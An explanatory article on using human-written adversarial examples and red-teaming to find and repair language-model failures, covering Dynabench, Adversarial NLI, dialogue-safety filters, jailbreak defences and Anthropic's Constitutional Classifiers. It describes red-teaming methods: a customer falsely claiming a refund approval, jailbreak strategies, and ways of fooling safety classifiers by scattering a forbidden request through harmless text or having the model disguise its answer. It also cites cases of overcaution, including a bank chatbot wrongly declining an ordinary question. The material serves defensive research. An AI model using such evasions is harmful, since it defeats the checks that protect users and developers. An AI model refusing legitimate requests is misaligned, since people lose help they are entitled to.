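# Human-written adversarial examples as feedback for repairing language models

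## What human-written counterexamples are and how they are collected

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict, classify or write language. A human-written counterexample is an input that a person wrote and such a model got wrong, paired with a correct answer or verdict that other people have confirmed. Developers collect counterexamples to find where a model fails, and they train the model further on them so that it stops failing there.

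By definition, a human-written counterexample must be confirmed by other people. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where writers look for examples that a model will misclassify but another person will not. This condition rules out nonsense and sentences too ambiguous for anyone to know the right answer. The writers, also called human attackers, may be paid online workers, experts or contestants. In adversarial data collection, they query a model as they write and try to make it err. In ordinary data collection, people write examples for the same task with no model to fool.

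A well-known case began as a joke on social media in February 2026. The question is whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is drive, because the car has to be there. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times. Five models answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did.

### Why an accurate model can fail on easy inputs

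Developers usually test a model on questions that resemble its training data and report the average score, which can hide repeated failures on one kind of question. If 20 questions in a thousand depend on the word "not" and the model gets all 20 wrong, it can still score 98 percent.

Many such failures come from shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). Researchers have documented this closely in language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence B follows from a passage A. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only sentence B, which should have made the task impossible. The classifier still found the right label, out of three, for about 67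 percent of one large dataset and 53 percent of another, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording, such as negation.

Another shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever all the words of B occur in A. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test on which this rule and two related ones fail, and models with good scores on the standard data did very badly on it. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found newer and larger models that also use a shortcut, in which they associate sentence patterns with subject areas. A model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is located may give the same answer to the nonsense string "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as the question.

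A right answer can also come from a shortcut. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired car-wash questions with near-identical ones in which the hidden condition no longer applies (someone going to the car wash for a gift card can walk). One model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly in every trial where the condition applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18 percent of trials where the condition did not apply, compared with 10 percent for human raters. Some of its correct answers therefore probably reflect a habit of caution.

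Models also fail on some constructions because they are rare. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, point out that training minimises average error, so a model can get a rare construction wrong with almost no effect on that average. People handle such constructions from an early age.

Some users want the model to fail. Ettinger and colleagues expected people to break any released system for fun, and some users have worse motives. A person who has learned how to trigger a failure can produce it every time, even if it occurs only once in a million ordinary conversations. Kiela and colleagues therefore consider the worst case more interesting than the average case for systems that matter.

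### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of collecting counterexamples, checking them and retraining the model. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) and *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describe their rounds in enough detail to follow. Both projects studied language inference and hired writers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

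Wallace and colleagues admitted only workers who had labelled five practice items correctly. Each worker then got a passage and had to write sentences about it that the model would misjudge. Nie and colleagues also set the label beforehand, so one worker had to write a sentence that was "definitely correct" given the passage, and another had to write one that was "definitely incorrect". Both teams paid a bonus for a sentence that fooled the model and then passed a check. Without this check, a worker could collect the bonus by attaching a false label to an easy sentence.

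The writer submits a sentence and immediately sees the model's prediction. Nie and colleagues also showed the probability of each label, so a writer could tell whether a change of wording had made the model less confident even when its answer stayed the same. They allowed five tries per passage in the first round and ten afterwards. Wallace and colleagues asked for ten sentences on one passage, to give the writer time to learn how the model behaves. Because a single model may have quirks that no other model shares, Nie and colleagues used several separately trained versions from the second round on, and picked one at random for each turn.

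Other workers then check each sentence by labeling it themselves. In Wallace and colleagues' procedure, they do not see the writer's label, and nobody may both write and check. If all three checkers agree, the sentence stays. If they split, two more people label it, and it stays only if four of the five agree. Checkers can also flag a sentence as spam or as badly ungrammatical, and two flags remove it.

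Human checkers do not confirm many of the model's apparent errors. In the first round of data collection by Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7 percent of sentences, but the fooling rate, which counts only errors the checkers confirmed, was 18.3 percent. In the second round, checking reduced the rate from 16.6 percent to 8.1 percent, so the checkers did not confirm about half of the apparent errors.

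The car-wash question suggests why. Wunderlich's article also reports a poll in which 10,000 people chose between the same two buttons, and only 71.5 percent pressed "drive". If checkers were drawn at random from those people, the rule of Wallace and colleagues would add the question to the training data with the right answer about 59 percent of the time and with the wrong answer about 4 percent of the time, and would discard it otherwise. More careful checkers would do better, but whether people find an input easy has to be measured.

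**Retraining.** Wallace and colleagues continued training the model on all the sentences collected so far, except for 50 of each round's 550, which they held back to decide when to stop training. Nie and colleagues also trained on sentences that the model had judged correctly. They reserved for testing the sentences from certain workers that were confirmed to have fooled the model, so that a model could not score better by learning individual writers' habits.

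The new model then replaces the old one in the writers' interface, and the next round begins. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds of about a day each. The fooling rate fell over time for writers who faced the updated model and stayed roughly level for a separate group whose model never changed. A trick that worked in an earlier round may no longer earn a bonus, which pushes writers to look for new ones.

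### A small example

In an invented example, passage A is "In March the museum lent a bronze statue to the city library. A visitor damaged the statue there, and the library sent it back in June." The writer has to produce a sentence B, and the possible labels are "follows" and "does not follow".

The writer starts with "The statue is still at the library" and labels it "does not follow". The model predicts the same label, which is not an error, so the writer earns no bonus and tries something subtler.

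The writer submits "The statue spent the spring at the library" with the label "follows". The model answers "does not follow", so the writer appears to have fooled it. Two of three checkers choose "follows", but the third objects that the loan may have begun on the last day of March. Two more checkers also split, making the vote three to two. The item is dropped because it needs agreement from four of the five. The model may have been wrong, but the correct label is too uncertain to use for training.

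In the next attempt, the writer reuses the passage's words but swaps the lender and borrower: "The library lent a bronze statue to the museum." The label is "does not follow". The model answers "follows", perhaps relying on word overlap. All three checkers choose "does not follow", so the sentence becomes a counterexample.

The stored training item consists of passage A, the sentence about the library lending the statue, and the label "does not follow". A project may also store the model's wrong answer and the writer's guess at its cause for later analysis. In retraining, the model receives the passage and the sentence as input and is trained to output the confirmed label.

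### What counterexamples are not

Developers also correct models with other kinds of human feedback, such as preference labels and demonstrations. A preference label is a person's judgement that one model output is better than another for the same input. A demonstration is a good answer that a person writes for the model to imitate, whether or not the model has failed on that input.

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. People do this by hand when they write counterexamples against a chatbot's safety training. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes the inputs.

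A separate line of research uses programs to make small changes to existing text, such as swapping a character or substituting a word, and keeps the changes that flip the model's answer. The method came from image recognition, where a program can alter pixels without changing what a person sees. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) points out that a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning, in which case the model's new answer may be right. A human writer keeps track of the meaning and can also write from scratch. Starting from existing text may still help, though. For judging whether a review is positive or negative, Kiela and colleagues got more varied sentences from workers who edited a real review than from workers who invented one.

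It also matters whether a counterexample is used to test a model or to repair it. The first test set of Nie and colleagues contained only sentences that had fooled one version of BERT, a language model from 2018, so that version scored zero on it. RoBERTa, a stronger related model trained on the same two inference datasets, scored 47.6 percent. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in ability and part reflects how the sentences were selected, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes. In a keynote to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Sam Bowman accepted the method as a source of training data and as a way to find out when models fail. But he argued that it cannot produce a usable fixed benchmark, because it distorts the mix of cases and penalises systems that resemble the one the writers were fooling.

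The same caution applies to newer tests. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of 1,145 everyday questions. They had kept those questions because a model failed them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models go wrong in daily use.

### Where the method came from

The procedure comes from a software security contest. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three contests that its authors ran in 2015 with 116 teams in all. Teams first wrote programs to a given specification. Other teams then looked for defects in those programs and had to prove each one with a test case. Finally, the builders fixed their programs, and reported failures resolved by the same fix counted as one defect.

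The organisers had a reference program that behaved correctly, and their system accepted a report only if the reference program passed the test and the program reported as faulty failed it. In one contest, the system rejected 15,314 of 24,796 submitted test cases under this rule. Language has no reference program, so the human checkers do this job instead.

Ettinger and colleagues adapted the contest to language in 2017, keeping the building and breaking but not the fixing. In the main task, systems judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers took a real sentence and changed it slightly, for instance from "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", and a pair counted as a break if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. Each of the six systems broke on between 24 and 29 percent of the pairs. Most of the successful pairs broke several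 systems, which suggests that the systems shared weaknesses. The two teams of breakers who worked by hand with a range of linguistic tricks scored 31 and 29 points. A team that generated its changes largely by program scored 19, although it did as well as the other two against one system.

The breakers labelled their own examples. The organisers later found some of these labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check at least the disputed ones in future. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues restored the fixing phase, using crowd workers as breakers and retraining the model after every round.

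### What people disagree about

Almost everyone agrees that people can find errors this way, but they disagree about how useful the errors are, and above all about whether retraining on them improves a model on other kinds of input. A model retrained on the statue sentence should handle other sentences that reverse lender and borrower. It may or may not get better at handling irony, or a hostile user who tries something no writer thought of. The amount of data seems to matter. On a test that experts wrote without a model, Wallace and colleagues found that training on ordinary data worked better for the first four rounds, but training on adversarial data worked better after twenty.

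Cost is also a problem, because counterexamples become harder to find as the model improves. In the study by Nie and colleagues, writers made an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, though the limit on attempts had also doubled. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same money would do more good if spent on preference labels or demonstrations.

It is not clear that people need to write the counterexamples themselves. Wu and colleagues had experts write a small set of seed trap questions, then used language models to generate more from them, disguise them and screen them. Some researchers would have models write the seeds too. Others doubt that a program will produce the examples a determined person would.

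## How a written counterexample is turned into a repair

In the language-inference projects, the right answer was a single label, so the researchers could add each confirmed counterexample directly to the training data. A chatbot writes whole replies, and the same message may have many acceptable ones. Its developers can retrain it on a better reply, train it to favour a good reply over the bad one, add a separate classifier that blocks bad replies, or rewrite the chatbot's instructions.

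Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers and issue refunds. The shop refunds purchases within 30 days. After that, a member of staff has to approve the refund and record the approval in the order file, which the model can read. A tester plays a customer whose purchase is 60 days old and writes that a member of staff approved the refund by phone yesterday. The file contains no approval, but the model apologises for the delay and issues the refund. Two other members of staff read the conversation and the file, and both say the model should have declined, which makes the conversation a counterexample.

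### Retraining on a corrected reply

The most direct repair is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. A staff member writes the reply the model should have given, which is that the order file contains no approval, so the model cannot pay, but it will ask a supervisor to look into the phone call. In the training example, the input is the shop's policy, the order file and the conversation up to the mistake, and the target is the corrected reply.

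A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

where x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the corrected reply. The loss falls as the model gives those tokens higher probabilities. The bad reply appears nowhere in the formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one.

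A few training examples based on a counterexample can teach the model the wrong rule. If every customer in the new data who mentions a colleague's approval gets a refusal, "refuse when someone mentions a colleague" fits the data as well as the real policy. The developer therefore adds conversations in which the file contains the approval and the right reply is to pay. The developer also mixes in older training data, because a model trained only on the new cases can get worse at other tasks.

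Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) observed this kind of side effect in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. They took a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative and fine-tuned it on reviews containing slang, such as "bomb" meaning something very good. Sixteen labelled examples were enough to match the accuracy of the method they were proposing as an alternative to fine-tuning. But as they added examples, accuracy fell on a control set where the same words had their usual meanings, as in a sentence about police finding a bomb at a restaurant.

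Fine-tuning can change how the refund model treats unsupported claims, including those in wordings the tester never tried. It cannot supply missing information, so a model that is not given the order file will still be unable to tell a real approval from an invented one. Fine-tuning also suits stable rules better than changing ones, since a model trained on a 30-day limit may need more training when the shop changes the limit to 45 days.

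### Pairing the bad reply with a good one

A developer can also use the bad reply in a preference pair. The pair has the same input as before, with the reply that paid the refund marked as worse and the corrected reply marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

An ordinary preference label may compare two wrong outputs. If the refund model wrongly pays in both, the label can only record which reply was more polite. Here a person has supplied a reply that follows the policy, so the two replies differ in whether they make the mistake.

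Training on the pair also teaches the model whatever else differs between the two replies. If the corrected reply is longer and more formal, the model may learn to be long and formal. A careful editor keeps the apology and the tone and changes only the decision. It also helps to add a second item in which the order file does contain the approval and the preferred and rejected replies are swapped. Length and tone then cannot explain which reply is preferred, because the preference depends on whether the file contains the approval.

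A preference pair records only which of two replies is better. Declining is better than paying, but asking for the colleague's name before declining might be better still, and the model will not learn that from this pair. Like fine-tuning on the corrected reply, training on such pairs makes the mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

### Adding a separate classifier

A classifier can block messages that break the rules without any change to the chatbot. Its input is the customer's message, the chatbot's reply or both. For the refund case, the training item consists of the order file, the conversation and the reply, labeled "breaks policy". A matching item with a recorded approval is labeled "allowed".

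The classifier needs the reply, the conversation and the file together. If it checks only customers' messages, it has to block everyone who mentions a colleague's approval, including those who are telling the truth. If it checks only replies, it can't distinguish a wrongly promised refund from a legitimate one. Even with all three, it can only stop the payment, so the shop also needs something to replace the blocked reply, such as a handover to a member of staff.

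A better option for this rule is to have the shop's payment software reject any late refund that has no recorded approval, so that nothing the customer writes can change the result. Classifiers are more useful for rules that nobody can write as a simple check, such as a ban on insulting people.

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) compared a classifier with retraining as ways to make a chatbot safer. They asked crowd workers to chat naturally with a bot for 14 turns while trying to goad it into saying something offensive. The workers marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The team collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Workers drew more unsafe replies, and wrote fewer unsafe messages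 themselves, when the instructions told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity.

The researchers trained a classifier on these conversations and on older data, and had it check both the user's message and the bot's reply. When it flagged either, the bot changed the subject to one from a list of safe topics. They then tested several systems on 180 more conversations of the same kind, and people judged the safety of each reply. The unprotected bot replied safely 55 percent of the time, and the bot with the classifier did so 94.4 percent of the time. People who compared conversations from the two showed no significant preference for either.

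To retrain the bot, Xu and colleagues ran a classifier over its original training data. Wherever the classifier flagged a message or a reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They also tuned how often the bot trained on these altered examples relative to the ordinary ones. The retrained bot replied safely 78.3 percent of the time. Used as a separate filter, the same classifier reached 83.9 percent, an advantage of about six points over retraining. The 94.4 percent result came from a stronger classifier, so comparing it with the retrained bot's score exaggerates the advantage of a separate filter.

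Xu and colleagues also note that developers can improve a separate classifier without changing the bot, but that the classifier takes extra computing power and anyone who downloads an openly released bot can remove it.

The new conversations helped the classifier on the new test, where its F1 score was 80.8, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without them. F1 combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Some of this lead must come from the training and test conversations having been collected in the same way. Xu and colleagues did not train a classifier on friendly conversations with the same bots, so their results don't show how much the writers' hostile intent mattered.

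### Making many examples out of one attack

A developer who discovers a new attack on a released model may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough to build a defense. They used six published strategies for getting a model to answer harmful requests. For each strategy, they took one successful attack and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations that applied the same approach to other requests. They then used the imitations and a set of harmless questions to fine-tune a classifier that screens users' messages.

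The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the model misbehaves as the attacker intended. Averaged over three chatbots, it fell by 99.6 percent for new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6 percent for altered versions of the strategies. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12 percent when the researchers trained the classifier on copies of the single observed attack, and about 1.3 percent when they used all the imitations. A simpler defence, which filtered out text matching patterns written by a language model, also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than the classifier did.

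The classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. But Peng and colleagues point out that the harmless questions in training and testing came from the same collection of real chats, which the original classifier had probably not been trained on. Training on that collection may therefore explain part of the result.

These attacks came from software that implements published methods, so the experiment tests the repair but provides little evidence about human attackers. It also assumes that the developer notices a successful attack soon afterwards. Peng and colleagues accept that this method alone may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do great damage, and that attackers who know about it may design attacks that evade it.

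### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built classifiers from a list of rules instead of waiting for attacks to copy. The list, called a "constitution", sets out in plain language what is forbidden and what is allowed. Under chemical weapons, for example, scaling up production of restricted chemicals is forbidden, but explaining high-school chemistry is allowed. A language model wrote questions and answers for each item. Programs then translated and paraphrased them and wrapped them in known kinds of attack, and automated red-teaming supplied more examples. One classifier screened questions and another screened answers.

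Anthropic invited 405 people to test the result, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No method they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

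One reported attack seemed to succeed only because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Engineers had to fix the software around the classifier, since more training data would not have solved the problem.

The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's public website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons with a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and more varied training data. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent. The guarded model resisted more than 95 percent of a set of attacks whose methods had been kept out of the training data, compared with 14 percent for the unguarded model. Programs had assembled those attacks, partly from ideas that Anthropic's own testers had used against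 earlier prototypes. Participants in the bounty programme never attacked this version.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that succeeded against the earlier design in further testing. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a longer harmless text. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't been given the question. As in the refund problem, the reply is fine on its own but wrong in context. The team replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. The testers' findings changed the classifier's input, which adding their attacks to the training data would not have done.

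Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the team next screened exchanges with a classifier that needs little compute and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

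Training the probe raised a difficulty, because it has to judge an answer that is still unfinished. A harmful answer often opens harmlessly, and the same opening can lead to a harmless answer. If every position in the text carries the label of the whole exchange, training pushes the probe towards suspicion of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position t by

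w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions and τ is a constant. Positions with low scores then count for very little, so the probe can rate an innocent opening as harmless without penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues report for each design. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

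| Design | Serious breaks found | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one second | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier second | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

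The saving in computing is clearly large, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge. Testers found two serious breaks in the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries, where the earlier design's rate predicts about four, which is weak evidence of improvement. The three newer designs together had 8 where that rate predicts about 19, which is better evidence, although the target questions and rewards also changed. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073 percent.

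Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found such a method against the previous version either, but experts outside the programme had, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Rewriting the instructions and keeping the test

Most companies that build on a language model do not train it themselves, so when it fails they change the instructions they give it before every conversation. For example, a shop whose model grants late refunds to customers who claim that someone approved them could add: "A customer's statement that someone approved a refund is not an approval. Pay a late refund only if the order file records an approval. Otherwise, say that you cannot find one and offer to ask a supervisor."

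The shop should also store the failed conversation and its order file as a permanent test, which the model passes if it does not pay. A second test with a recorded approval checks that the model still pays when it should. Staff rerun all the stored tests whenever they edit the instructions or move to a new model, because a corrected sentence may stop working with the next model.

For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build products with language models. The interviewees mostly preferred editing instructions to fine-tuning because it was faster and cheaper. Their tests were often an informal list of examples in a shared document, and after a small edit they usually looked at a few outputs and judged them by intuition.

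Lee and Kahng built a tool to make this more systematic. In one of their examples, a customer asks a bank's chatbot how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot declines because it mistakes this for an employment question. The user marks the reply as wrong and gives a reason, for example that the chatbot should answer credit score questions whatever else the customer mentions. The tool writes three similar questions, and the user labels the chatbot's replies to those. It then proposes a new line for the chatbot's instructions and reruns every stored test.

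Asking for a reason and trying similar cases seems to make the repair more general. In a simulation, Lee and Kahng replaced the users with fixed rules for moderating online comments, and measured how often the model agreed with those rules on 20 real comments. Agreement started at 40.3 percent. A single revision raised it to 42.8 percent when based on the failure alone, and to 50.2 percent when it also used the reason and the similar cases. In a longer run, agreement levelled off at about 59 percent after seven revisions, so many errors remained.

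Sixteen university students also wrote moderation instructions, for ten minutes with the tool and ten minutes with a plain editor. The models they produced with the tool matched their own judgements better, with an average F1 score of 0.69 against 0.56. About 52 percent of the test cases they collected with the tool exposed an error, compared with 27 percent when they had to think of every case themselves. The plain editor lacked both the generated cases and the suggested revisions, so the study cannot separate their effects. Each student alone decided what counted as correct, whereas a company would want several people to agree.

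Written instructions are easy to read, change and withdraw, which suits a shop whose refund policy may change. But the model may not follow them, and each new rule can conflict with an older one. Customers also write into the same input, so they can argue with the rules. When the stored test passes, the shop knows that this customer's wording no longer works, but it has to try other wordings to learn more.

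### An earlier idea: patches in plain language

Murty and colleagues wanted corrections that people could write as a sentence and that would apply only where relevant. Their patches have the form "if c, then q", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." In 2022, placing the patch in front of the input worked poorly. The model they used often changed its answer where the patch did not apply.

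They therefore trained two extra components. One estimates the probability g(x, c) that condition c holds for input x. The other, I(x, q), gives the answer that follows if the model takes q into account. With f(x) as the original model's answer, the patched answer is

g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x).

For example, the original model might give a review that calls the tacos "the bomb" a 20 percent probability of being positive. If the condition holds with probability g = 0.9 and the second component gives 95 percent, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5 percent. For a sentence about police finding a bomb, g should be close to zero, so the original model's answer should barely change.

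The training data for these components contained invented words whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could get the answer right only by reading the patch. Patches for slang raised accuracy on the affected reviews from 89.1 to 93.2 percent without harming performance on the control set. On a task of deciding whether a text describes two people as married, seven patches raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9, and the researchers needed more than 100 labelled examples to get the same gain from fine-tuning. But six of the seven patches lowered the score when used alone, because the first component often applied them where they did not belong. With all seven available, the system could usually pick a more suitable one.

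The system could apply only one patch to each input, slowed down as the number of patches grew, and needed templates for each type of patch in advance.

### What developers do with testers' findings

A developer may review a tester's report before deciding whether to train on it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a review in which staff decide whether the reported behaviour breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they may have to write one or change their view of what the model should do. The refund shop could face this problem if its policy did not specify whether an approval by phone counts.

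OpenAI turned some testers' findings into automated tests. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading, sexual and self-harm images. The company used their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write more of the same kind, and checked automatically that the system refused or rewrote the ones that broke OpenAI's rules. Other findings led to changes in the product. When testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI developed safeguards as well as tests for voices other than the approved ones.

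Anthropic's two papers show a similar mixture. Sharma and colleagues say they trained their prototype on generated examples, automated attacks and a pool of harmless data, and that they omit some details for security. Cunningham and colleagues used testers' attacks to set the threshold of the first classifier in their two-stage design, which uses less compute than the second. They also evaluated their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training, which implies that other testers' work was. Nie and colleagues had also reserved some writers for testing only, so that a model could not benefit from having learned their habits.

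## The view that human attackers teach what ordinary data leaves out

Retraining on counterexamples is worthwhile only if they contain something ordinary data lacks, and the researchers who developed the method argue that they do. Someone paid to write hundreds of examples tends to repeat whatever comes easily, such as an insult built on a swear word or a question that copies the passage's wording. A model soon gets such examples right, and another thousand of them add little.

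When people write examples against a live model, they succeed only if the model fails, so easy examples go unrewarded. If the model relies on biases as shortcuts, they "will allow humans to fool the models", as Nie and colleagues put it, and training on the resulting examples can then remove those biases. Writers then have to find another weakness. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) called this a "virtuous cycle" and compared it to an oral exam, which a student cannot pass by memorising facts because the examiner asks unexpected questions.

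If the argument is right, people who attack a model should write language that differs from ordinary data. A model trained on that language should handle new attacks better than one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Four projects from 2019 and 2020 provide the main early evidence.

### Offensive messages written to pass a filter

Dinan and colleagues trained a BERT-based filter for offensive messages on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that the filter would pass but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the filter and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the newest one. For comparison, crowd workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no filter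 to beat.

People labelled samples of 100 messages without knowing their origin. They found profanity in 13 percent of the ordinary messages and in none of the first-round adversarial ones. The adversarial messages more often used negation (23 percent against 12), figurative language (19 against 11) and allusions that require knowledge of the world (14 against 8). One writer, for example, called people snakes hiding in the grass, without using an offensive word. The word "not" appeared in 2.8 percent of the ordinary messages, 5.8 percent of the first-round adversarial messages and 9.8 percent of the third-round ones.

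The filter also became harder to beat. Workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The table shows the F1 scores of different versions of the filter at identifying offensive messages. Each test had nine harmless messages for every offensive one.

| Test messages | Original filter | With 3,000 ordinary messages | With one adversarial round | With three adversarial rounds |
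|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 |

The zeros occur only because the researchers selected messages that had got past that version of the filter. The high scores in the last column partly reflect training on messages from the same rounds.

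The third-round test allows a fairer comparison of two filters, since neither was trained on third-round messages. The filter trained on one round of adversarial messages scored 32.1, while the one trained on three times as many ordinary messages scored 13.7. This supports the claim that training on early attacks helps a model handle later ones, although the test contained only 100 offensive messages.

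The experiment had another weakness. The workers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless ones came from a separate collection of small talk. A filter could therefore do well partly by learning to tell the two collections apart.

Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it. The average score against the third-round filter went back up to 2.89, because some replies are offensive only in context, and three rounds of single-message attacks had not prepared the filter for them. For example, when someone in the conversation said that they loved to read, one worker answered that reading the menu didn't count.

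### Three rounds of language inference

Nie and colleagues tried the method on a much larger scale, collecting 16,946, 45,460 and 100,459 training items in three successive rounds. The fooling rate fell to 8.1 percent by the second round, then rose slightly to 8.6 percent in the third. But the third round also added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9 percent.

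After training on ordinary data, RoBERTa scored 47.6, 25.4 and 22.1 percent on the three rounds' tests of confirmed failures, where guessing would give about 33. After also training on data from all three rounds and one more ordinary dataset, it scored 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 percent. Scores also rose when the researchers replaced part of the ordinary data with the same amount of adversarial data, so the larger amount of data does not explain the gain. With this replacement, scores on similar sentences rose from 48.0 to 73.3 percent in the first round, from 24.8 to 42.4 in the second and from 31.1 to 40.5 in the third.

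Another of their checks makes the gain less impressive. They trained RoBERTa on sentence B without the passage. When trained on ordinary data only, this version scored 29.4 percent on the second test and 32.2 percent on the third. Training on all the data raised those scores to 46.3 and 42.8 percent, within three points of the version that read both texts.

The wording of the adversarial sentences evidently contained clues to the label, much as Gururangan and colleagues had found in ordinary data. Much of the improvement in the last two rounds could come from those clues rather than better reading. Nie and colleagues concluded instead that the tests were too hard for the best models of the time. In the first round, the version that read both texts did far better, scoring 73.8 percent against 49.7 for the version that did not.

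The results also provide little evidence that training on one round of adversarial data prepares a model for the next. BERT trained on ordinary data scored 28.8 percent on the third test. Adding the first round raised this to 29.3 percent, and adding the second raised it to 33.4 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Only training on third-round data brought a large gain, to 46.1 percent.

However, Nie and colleagues' test makes such progress hard to see because it contains only sentences that fooled a RoBERTa model already trained on the first two rounds. If those rounds had taught RoBERTa to handle a kind of sentence, that kind was unlikely to get into the test.

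### Whether a weak opponent is good enough

Collecting data takes months, and by then a stronger model may have replaced the one the writers attacked. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, tested whether the old attacks are still useful. Their workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. A question succeeded if the model's answer shared too few words with the highlighted one.

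The researchers ran the task separately against three increasingly strong models, BiDAF (2017), BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, a large collection of ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4 percent of the time, BERT 47.1 percent and RoBERTa 44.0 percent. They wrote 12,000 questions against each model, 10,000 of them for training.

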